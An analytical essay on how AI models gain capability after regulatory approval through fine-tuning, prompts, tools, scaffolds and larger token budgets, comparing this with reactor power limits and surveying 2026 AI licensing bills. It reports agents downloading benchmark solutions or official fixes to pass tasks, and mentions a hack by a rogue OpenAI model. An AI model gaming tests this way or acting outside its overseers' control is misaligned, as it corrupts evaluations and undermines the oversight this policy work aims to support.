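# AI capability that grows after approval: third-party fine-tuning, scaffolding, better elicitation and the design of licences

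## What a reactor licence fixes and what an approved AI model leaves open

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced AI model, and perhaps before training one. Regulators would base approval largely on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Those tests describe the model as it was when tested. Afterwards, other people can train it further, connect it to other software, build programs around it or give it more computing time, and each of these changes can make it more capable. The developer that holds the approval, called the licensee, may have played no part in the change and may not know about it.

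A US reactor licence caps the reactor's thermal power, which limits how much of the most dangerous short-lived radioactive material the plant can contain. A regulator who approves a reactor therefore knows roughly how large the hazard will be ten years later. No one has found a quantity that could be capped to limit the hazard from an AI model in the same way.

### The power limit in a reactor licence

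The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors, and every licence sets a maximum thermal power in megawatts. *Power Uprates*, a chapter of an NRC training manual, defines this as the highest rate at which the core may transfer heat to its coolant. Many of the plant's safety analyses use this limit as an input.

An operator that wants to run a reactor at higher power, a change the industry calls a power uprate, needs an amendment to its licence. An NRC web page, also titled *Power Uprates*, explains that the operator may change the licensed power limit only after the agency approves. Requests follow the ordinary procedure for amendments. According to NRC's *Regulatory Process for Submitting/Reviewing Power Uprate Requests*, the agency publishes a notice of each application in the Federal Register and gives the public 30 days to comment. The NRC has approved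 increases as high as 20 percent, usually with major changes to turbines, pumps and transformers. Small increases also need an amendment. NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3*, a letter to that plant's operator, records amendments that raised the limit from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts, or 1.6 percent.

One substance shows what the cap achieves. Iodine-131 is a radioactive form of iodine that a reactor makes when uranium atoms split. It escapes easily from damaged fuel, collects in the human thyroid and has a half-life of about eight days. DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, gave applicants to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, a way to work out how far a reactor should stand from people. They assumed 3.2 × 10¹⁶ fissions per second for each megawatt of heat, and an iodine-131 yield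 of 2.9 percent, which means that about 29 fissions in every thousand lead to one atom of it. After a month or two of steady running the iodine decays as fast as fission makes it, so the decays per second equal the atoms made per second. A curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ decays per second. The inventory at equilibrium is therefore

(3.2 × 10¹⁶ × 0.029) ÷ (3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 25,000 curies per megawatt.

A reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts holds about 75 million curies of iodine-131. The estimate changes slightly with the constants used. *New MNRC MHA Source Term*, an accident calculation for a research reactor, uses a fission yield of 2.89 percent. At 200 million electronvolts per fission, that yield gives about 24,000 curies per megawatt, or 73 million in all. NRC's *RASCAL 4*, the manual for a program that estimates radiation doses during an emergency, gives 26,700 curies per megawatt from a detailed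 simulation of the fuel, or 80 million in all. Running the plant for longer does not raise any of these figures, but increasing its power does, and that requires a licence amendment.

The regulator can use the licensed power to estimate the radiation dose to people outside the site. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that in a severe accident half the iodine would reach the air of the reactor building, half of this would stick to surfaces, and the building would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day. They then calculated how the wind would spread the leak and compared the result with a reference dose to the thyroid of 300 rem over two hours at the site boundary. Each step is a multiplication, so the iodine dose at a given distance rises in direct proportion to the licensed power. By their constants, the Peach Bottom amendments added about 1.6 million curies to the 99 million already in each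 core, and anyone could have calculated this before the NRC approved them.

The licence fixes only the size of the core's inventory, and its cap works best for short-lived substances. Caesium-137, with a half-life of some 30 years, never reaches equilibrium in the core, and RASCAL 4 scales its quantity by burnup, the energy already drawn from the fuel. The cap also doesn't determine how much would escape in an accident. DiNunno and colleagues thought the contents of a core could be estimated "fairly closely" but called the amount released unpredictable, and they acknowledged that the total reaching the building could in theory be six times what they assumed. The estimated chance of an accident can also change later, since geologists and engineers revise their estimates of the earthquakes and floods that a site may face.

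### Weights, enhancements and budgets

An AI model of the kind that governments want to license consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to turn an input into an output. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes how developers make one. They assemble thousands of specialised chips and start with random weights, with which the model can do nothing useful. In the first and usually largest stage of training, called initial training or pretraining, they feed the model enormous quantities of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

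A model's finished weights are a file. The developer can keep that file on its own or a partner's computers and sell access over a network, which makes it a hosted model, or publish the file for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes it an open-weight model. The choice matters a good deal for licensing, because the provider of a hosted model can see how customers use it and can withdraw a feature, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once others have copies.

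The same set of weights can perform well or badly on a task, depending on what people do with it. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves through further training on a much smaller body of data, such as a few thousand worked examples from one field. A prompt is the text that a user or company gives the model, and its wording can affect how well the model performs. Tools are outside programs that the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a system for running code. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly, keeps notes, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results, so that the model can work through a long task in many steps. All of these are post-training enhancements, which are techniques that people apply after initial training to get more out of a model.

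The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, and it serves as a measure of the computing used when the model is run. A model with a large budget can try an approach, detect that it failed and try another.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. They listed five known techniques: fine-tuning, asking the model to reason step by step, giving it outside tools, using one model to search for better prompts for another, and building a model into a larger program. They also noted that training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished one cost vastly less. Outsiders matter so much because far more people could afford to use and adapt such a model than could afford to make it.

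### What a test measures

A little notation keeps these pieces apart. Choose one task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and write the model's capability on it as

C(m, e, b),

where m is the model as the developer submitted it, e is the set of enhancements in use and b is the token budget. A test before approval uses some particular enhancements e₀ and some particular budget b₀, and it reports C(m, e₀, b₀). That is one point on the function. Another team with the same weights, a better scaffold and ten times the budget would report another point, and neither team would have made a mistake.

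A licensing authority has a wider concern. It wants to know the most that anyone could get from the model with the techniques and money within reach. If E(t) is the set of enhancements that people have available at time t, and B(t) is the largest budget they can afford, the quantity of interest is

H(t) = the highest value of C(m, e, b) for any e in E(t) and any b up to B(t).

Researchers keep publishing new techniques, which enlarges E, and cheaper computing enlarges B. As long as access to the model stays the same, H(t) cannot fall, and it can rise even if the original weights don't change. The provider of a hosted model can keep H(t) lower by refusing to offer fine-tuning or by limiting tokens, but no one can do this for an open-weight model.

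Suppose a regulator approves the model at time t₀ on the strength of a test and discovers at a later time t₁ that it can do much more. The difference has two parts:

H(t₁) − C(m, e₀, b₀) = [H(t₀) − C(m, e₀, b₀)] + [H(t₁) − H(t₀)].

The first bracket is the elicitation gap on the day of approval. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, and the gap is the capability already within reach that they missed. The second bracket is the growth in capability since then. A better test shrinks only the first bracket.

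The formula somewhat oversimplifies capability. A new scaffold may greatly improve a model's programming without changing its skill at chemistry, so one number cannot describe both. Nobody can test every combination of enhancements to find the true maximum, so each test result is only a lower bound on H(t). A reactor's operator, by contrast, can measure the core's thermal power while the plant runs.

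### Three ways an approval can go out of date

The developer may improve its own model by fine-tuning the weights again, adding a tool or raising the token limit for paying customers. The reactor power uprate is a fairly good analogy here, because the licensee makes the change, knows about it in advance and can apply for an amendment. It is hard to decide how large a change should require an amendment.

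A third party may improve the model instead. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early example from March 2023, when Stanford University researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LaMA model on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. A company can also improve a hosted model without changing its weights, by connecting it to its own tools and scaffold. Nuclear licensing has no real counterpart to this, because an outsider cannot raise the power of someone else's reactor from a distance. A rule requiring the licensee to seek an amendment would miss these changes entirely. To cover them, a rule would have to bind the modifier, limit what the licensee may provide to others, or allow for such gains in the original approval.

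Finally, people may discover what the model could already do, without anyone improving anything. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before some abilities come to light. The nearest reactor equivalent is finding that an earlier estimate of earthquake hazard was too low, though the plant has not changed.

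In practice the second and third cases are hard to tell apart. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. This could count as improving the model or as discovering what it could already do, since the same prompt would have worked on the day of release. In the notation above, the answer depends on whether E(t₀) contains every technique that was possible at the time or only those that people knew. The narrower reading seems fairer for a licensing law, because a regulator can reasonably blame a licensee for leaving out a published technique but can hardly blame it for failing to invent one. The distinction matters less for public safety, because the danger is the same either way.

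Anderljung and colleagues had already described in 2023 how "post-deployment enhancements" could cause capability jumps that the original assessment would not have counted. They wanted regulation to cover the period after deployment as well as development and release, and they wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model's abilities appeared. Smith similarly thought it likely that many models would show new capabilities after a careful evaluation, and he suggested that a licence include a continuing duty to monitor the model in use.

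### Laws and bills in December 2026

Four laws matter most here, one European and three from US states. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models by decision.

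That threshold looks a little like a megawatt limit, being a single countable quantity that the developer controls, but it works differently. Crossing it brings duties, whereas a reactor operator may not exceed its limit at all. It also measures only what went into training. Caputo argues that the number loses its grip as developers get more of their gains from computing at the time of use, and that the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute would need a good deal of stretching to take those in. Part of Caputo's case was that returns from larger pretraining runs were fading, which other researchers disputed even then. The point about the threshold survives without that premise, because a scaffold or a bigger token budget leaves the training total exactly where it was. (How the Act classes a model that another company has modified is a separate question.)

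The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

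None of the four is a reactor-style licence, because none requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model or sets a limit on the model's capability. However, US practice has moved closer to licensing than US statute has. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

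The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, was the first of several proposals in Congress in the second half of that year. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. As introduced, it would set duties according to the developer's size. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments" among those duties. The ongoing assessments bear most directly on capability that grows after release. A second House bill, unveiled the same day after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

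In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not yet published any text.

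Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, would have put the burden on the government instead. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to go to court to stop a model, and that the judge would decide every question without deference to the department or the outside evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold for blocking at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim's sharpest criticism is that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress. That is a serious defect because the hazard can grow from one year to the next.

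By 5 December 2026 Congress had passed none of the three leading bills: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. MONITOR goes furthest, with a full licensing regime in which every advanced model needs approval before release.

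## How prompts, tools and scaffolds add capability

Four kinds of post-training enhancement leave a model's weights unchanged: a better prompt, new tools, a better scaffold, and a way of picking the best of several answers. None requires the developer's training data or thousands of chips. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can apply all four. Customers of a hosted model usually can too, because they control what they send to the model and what their own software does with its output.

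Researchers in 2023 estimated that prompts, tools and scaffolds could add as much capability as a many-fold increase in training. Comparisons from 2026, which used newer models and better controls, found mostly smaller gains and a few large ones.

### Prompts

Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting add only text, so anyone who can type can use them. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has little room to solve a problem with several steps if it must answer at once. Writing out each step lets the model use it to work out the next.

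The early gains were large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for PaLM, a Google model that came in several sizes. On two sets of arithmetic problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped the version with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) more than increasing its size to 540 billion would have.

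By 2026 most of this gain had disappeared, because developers now train models to reason at length without being prompted to. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), a request to think step by step adds very little to models trained for reasoning, and worked examples from standard datasets make them perform significantly worse. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists several earlier studies with similar results. In one, prompting techniques brought only small gains, while switching on a model's reasoning mode added 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. There are exceptions, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, which still benefit from solved examples in at least one kind of programming task.

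Licensing tests mostly benefit when a developer trains a technique into a model's weights, because a test of the finished model then includes its effect. However, an evaluator who still uses prompts from 2022 may underestimate a newer model.

### Tools

A tool gives the model information that the weights cannot supply, or lets it take actions that it could not take with the weights alone. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and a program carries it out and pastes the result into the model's next input. A calculator does exact arithmetic, and a search engine finds facts that were not in the training data. A system for running code lets the model try a program, read the error message and fix the fault. Connecting a tool takes a short program if the model has learned to write the requests.

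In 2023, teaching a model to use tools often meant fine-tuning it. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, but improved little at translation, although it had a translation tool. Developers now commonly teach models to call tools before release, so an outsider can add a new tool without changing the weights.

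*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) tested 11 versions of Qwen on nine benchmarks. The models had to turn a planning problem described in words into a program that finds the best solution. Those with more than a billion parameters did substantially better when they could run and repair their code than when they had to answer directly.

How a model uses a tool can matter as much as having it. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that required two searches of a text collection. One question concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never found Litto's entry in 128 attempts. A revised scaffold, using the same weights and search engine, searched instead for the name found in the first search. It found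 the entry in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

Some tools open up tasks that no model could do alone. Davidson and colleagues review another 2023 system, in which researchers connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Given an instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system searched the web, worked out a procedure, and wrote code for the robot and instructions for human helpers. Evaluators testing the same model in a chat window would have learned little about this ability.

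### Scaffolds

Many researchers call a scaffold a harness. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes another. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the model, so that one plans, some propose actions and others rate the proposals. Most also manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. On a long task, the record of earlier steps outgrows this limit, and a good scaffold condenses the record before the model loses access to important details.

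Building a scaffold need not take much work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent of a standard set of software repair tasks, compared with 77.6 percent with OpenHands, a far richer scaffold. Changing the model made a much larger difference. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 52.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent.

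AI systems can now write scaffolds as well. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave a coding agent the source code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far and told it to propose better ones. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. In one experiment, the agent designed a way for a model to look up similar solved problems before attempting olympiad mathematics. This method raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in the search. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compares how well AI models improve the scaffold around another model whose weights stay fixed. If models keep getting better at this, modifiers will need less expertise of their own.

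### Choosing among candidate answers

A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. If it solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88 percent. This overestimates the chance, because attempts by the same model tend to go wrong in the same way. Extra attempts also use more of the token budget, and they only help if the user can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

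This route adds a way to choose among a model's attempts. In programming, a user can run each candidate against a set of tests. For a problem with a single numerical answer, the most common answer is often a good choice. Another model, usually called a verifier, can also judge the attempts. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They pooled every attempt on the public leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9 percent of the tasks. Their own system reached 86.5 percent. In separate tests, a cheap verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the successful attempt over a failed one in at most 78 percent of pairs. Better judging could therefore improve results considerably without any improvement in the models that do the tasks.

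A system can also check an answer and send it back for correction. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes such a procedure, built around unmodified models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. With each model, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without hints. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that the next Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, could reach correct final solutions to these problems by itself. Its proofs often had gaps, but repeated checking noticeably improved them.

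### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on one benchmark may mean much more than a five-point gain on another. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much additional training would have produced the same improvement. They named this measure the compute-equivalent gain. Its calculation has four steps, in which C stands for training computing and not for the capability function C(m, e, b):

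1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with computing C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that benchmark as five times the training computing.

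In a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems, Cobbe and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat a model of 175 billion that the team had fine-tuned to give correct answers.

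All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio of training compute between these two models at 26. That fits a size of 6.7 billion parameters for the smaller model, the figure they use elsewhere, since 175 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 26. With the verifier, the smaller model did better than the larger one, so matching it through training alone would have taken more than 26 times the compute. Training the verifier took little compute, since it used 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05 percent of 300 billion. But each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to write and rate 100 solutions.

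Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for the other routes:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | above 20 for facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
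| LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible actions | above 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier with 100 candidates | above 26 on word problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) measures each enhancement by how much more training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. Most of the enhancements it studied were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The paper proposes a safety buffer to allow for later enhancements.

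The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on a single paper for each technique. They often had only two model sizes to compare, so many of the figures are lower bounds. Others are probably too high because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra computing look less useful than it was. When they fitted a curve to the data for one mathematics benchmark, they got a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own technique does best. The measure does not work for a system like the chemistry robot, since no amount of training would let a model handle liquids without equipment.

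A mathematics verifier that gives a gain of 26 on word problems doesn't make a model as capable overall as one with 26 times the training, because more training tends to help with almost everything, not just mathematics. Davidson and colleagues expected each added technique to bring less than the last, so multiplying the gains from several techniques would overstate their combined effect. By 2026 the figures were mainly of historical interest, because they describe models that had little training in reasoning or using tools. An outsider can't get the same gains again from a model whose developer has already built them in.

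### What the developer's own training leaves for others

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how much capability others could add to a model beyond what its developer had achieved. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering difficult science questions. METR had not used these tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task, by which point scores had levelled off.

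METR first kept a basic scaffold and changed only the version of GPT-4 inside it. The base version, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, solved 5 percent of the tasks, even with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. The version released in June 2023 solved 30 percent. Both came from the same initial training, so OpenAI's later training caused the rise. The rise was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

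METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first adopted OpenAI's format for chats and tool requests. It then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and reworked the prompts. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one that a reward model, trained by METR on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. These changes raised the score from 30 to 38 percent, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. Two public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

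A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a base model is poor at following instructions, keeping to a format and carrying on until a job is finished, and each of these faults causes failures on many different tasks. Once the developer has corrected these faults, more of the remaining failures come from missing knowledge or skill, which a scaffold cannot easily supply. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable after competent training for agent work. If so, a regulator who tests the finished model will face a much smaller elicitation gap than one who tests an early version.

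METR gave several reasons for doubt. It had chosen some groups of tasks because a similar agent could solve part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5 percent may be too low. Other problems suggest that outsiders could gain more than METR measured. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Its tasks were also mostly harmless ones that OpenAI had reason to train for. A developer has less reason to train a model for dangerous tasks, so an outsider might gain more on those. This last doubt seems the most serious for licensing, because regulators care about the dangerous tasks.

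An experiment from June 2026 produced a much larger gain. Four researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden AI judge would rate highly. The agent could request a limited number of the judge's ratings. The researchers gave it general advice on how to search for improvements and told it that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with a summary and the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score. When GPT-5.5 did the task with 1,000 ratings available, adding only the statement about learnability raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412.

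Without such help, the agents tended to give up early. Simply ordering them to keep working did not solve this. In 13 of 15 runs given that order, the agent eventually said it had no ideas left, although on average it still had more than half of its ratings unused. Fresh copies, without the whole history in their context, kept exploring for longer.

The difference from METR's result may come from the type of task. Persistence counts for more when writing a prompt for poems, which can always get a little better, than when repairing a server, which either works again or doesn't. There are also two reasons for caution about the doubling. The model was told in the added statement that an excellent solution existed, which nobody would know about an unsolved problem. Some of the gain also came from extra computing, since the best scaffolds used about 2.4 times as many tokens in one set of runs.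 Even so, both models had already been trained extensively for agent work, and the most effective addition was a few lines of plain English that any customer could have written. METR's 2024 conclusion evidently doesn't hold for every kind of task.

### One model in several scaffolds

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run the same model on the same tasks and change only the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. It also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking and nearly 48 on one leaderboard.

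Leaderboards are weak evidence, however. Lee and colleagues list results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that range from 58.0 percent in Claude Code to 81.8 percent in a scaffold called ForgeCode. They could not reproduce the ForgeCode result from the scaffold's public code. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* gives part of the explanation. In several trials ForgeCode's agent had downloaded the solution from the internet, and the organisers rescored those trials to zero. The next-best result, 76.4 percent, came from a scaffold that Lee and colleagues' own agent designed. They searched for that scaffold on the same 89 tasks they used to score it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

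Chance also makes the effect of a scaffold hard to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test with 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks. But Claude Sonnet's score moved by two tasks when the experimenters repeated a run with nothing changed.

Better-controlled studies disagree about how much of the gain remains once such problems are removed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on questions for a general assistant. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, leaving out runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only about 4 to 6 points. Starace had expected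 stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The gaps may be larger than a user would see in practice, because the simplest scaffold had a different web tool and every model ran with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan first may just be replacing reasoning that the model would have done with that mode on.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for these two commercial products over METR's simple scaffolds. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. METR resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5 percent.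 METR pointed out that companies design these products for users who check in on the work, and that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there.

The most thorough comparison is by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks and repeated runs without any change, to see how much scores vary by chance. They also cut off the internet, because in early trials 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents' attempts had fetched the official fix. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of the 45 hardest, for four of the models. Where a cell has several numbers, each is a separate run:

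| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was best across the models. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 percent of these tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run, while switching models changed 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. They found real effects for particular pairs of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than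 2 on the larger set.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 642 software tasks and three open-weight models, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. The scaffold had more influence on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

For a licence, the important question is whether new scaffolds will make an approved model more capable over time. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant gain for a fixed model, although its token use nearly doubled. This is only partly reassuring, because the task was software repair, for which developers train their models heavily, so METR's doubt about dangerous tasks remains. The effect also varies by field. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that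 changing the scaffold barely alters the ranking of models on one benchmark but greatly alters it on another, made up of tasks on live websites. It adds that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total. An unchanged average could therefore hide a gain on one dangerous task, although Liu and Han looked for a similar pattern in software repair and did not find it.

A scaffold can also raise a model's average score without helping it solve new problems. Kim and colleagues tested for this by giving each model many attempts at every task. On 100 problems in Chinese criminal law, an automatically improved scaffold raised the first-attempt accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter model by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the original scaffold. But over 64 attempts, the smaller model solved 56 of the problems at least once, up from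 53 in the original scaffold, while the larger model solved 60. The new scaffold had mainly helped the smaller model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Results were similar on the hardest search questions, where the improved scaffolds raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score over 128 attempts from 71 percent to at most 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for a model four times its size.

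A scaffold can make a model more dangerous just by making it succeed more often. If only one in fifty of the laboratory procedures a model writes is sound, an expert may be able to pick it out, but a novice cannot. A scaffold that made most of the procedures sound would give the novice nearly the same help that only the expert could get before.

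## How a larger computing budget at the time of use adds capability

The same model in the same scaffold can often do more if its user pays for more tokens, which takes no new technique or particular skill. Most of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. In its tests of hacking ability, recent models' performance kept improving with budgets up to 50 or 100 million tokens. In some other fields, such as medical advice, extra tokens made almost no difference.

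### What a model does with more tokens

An agent rereads its context at every step, so tokens add up quickly. With 100,000 tokens in its context, it can take about 100 steps on a budget of 10 million. If the budget runs out during a test, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent was one step from finishing.

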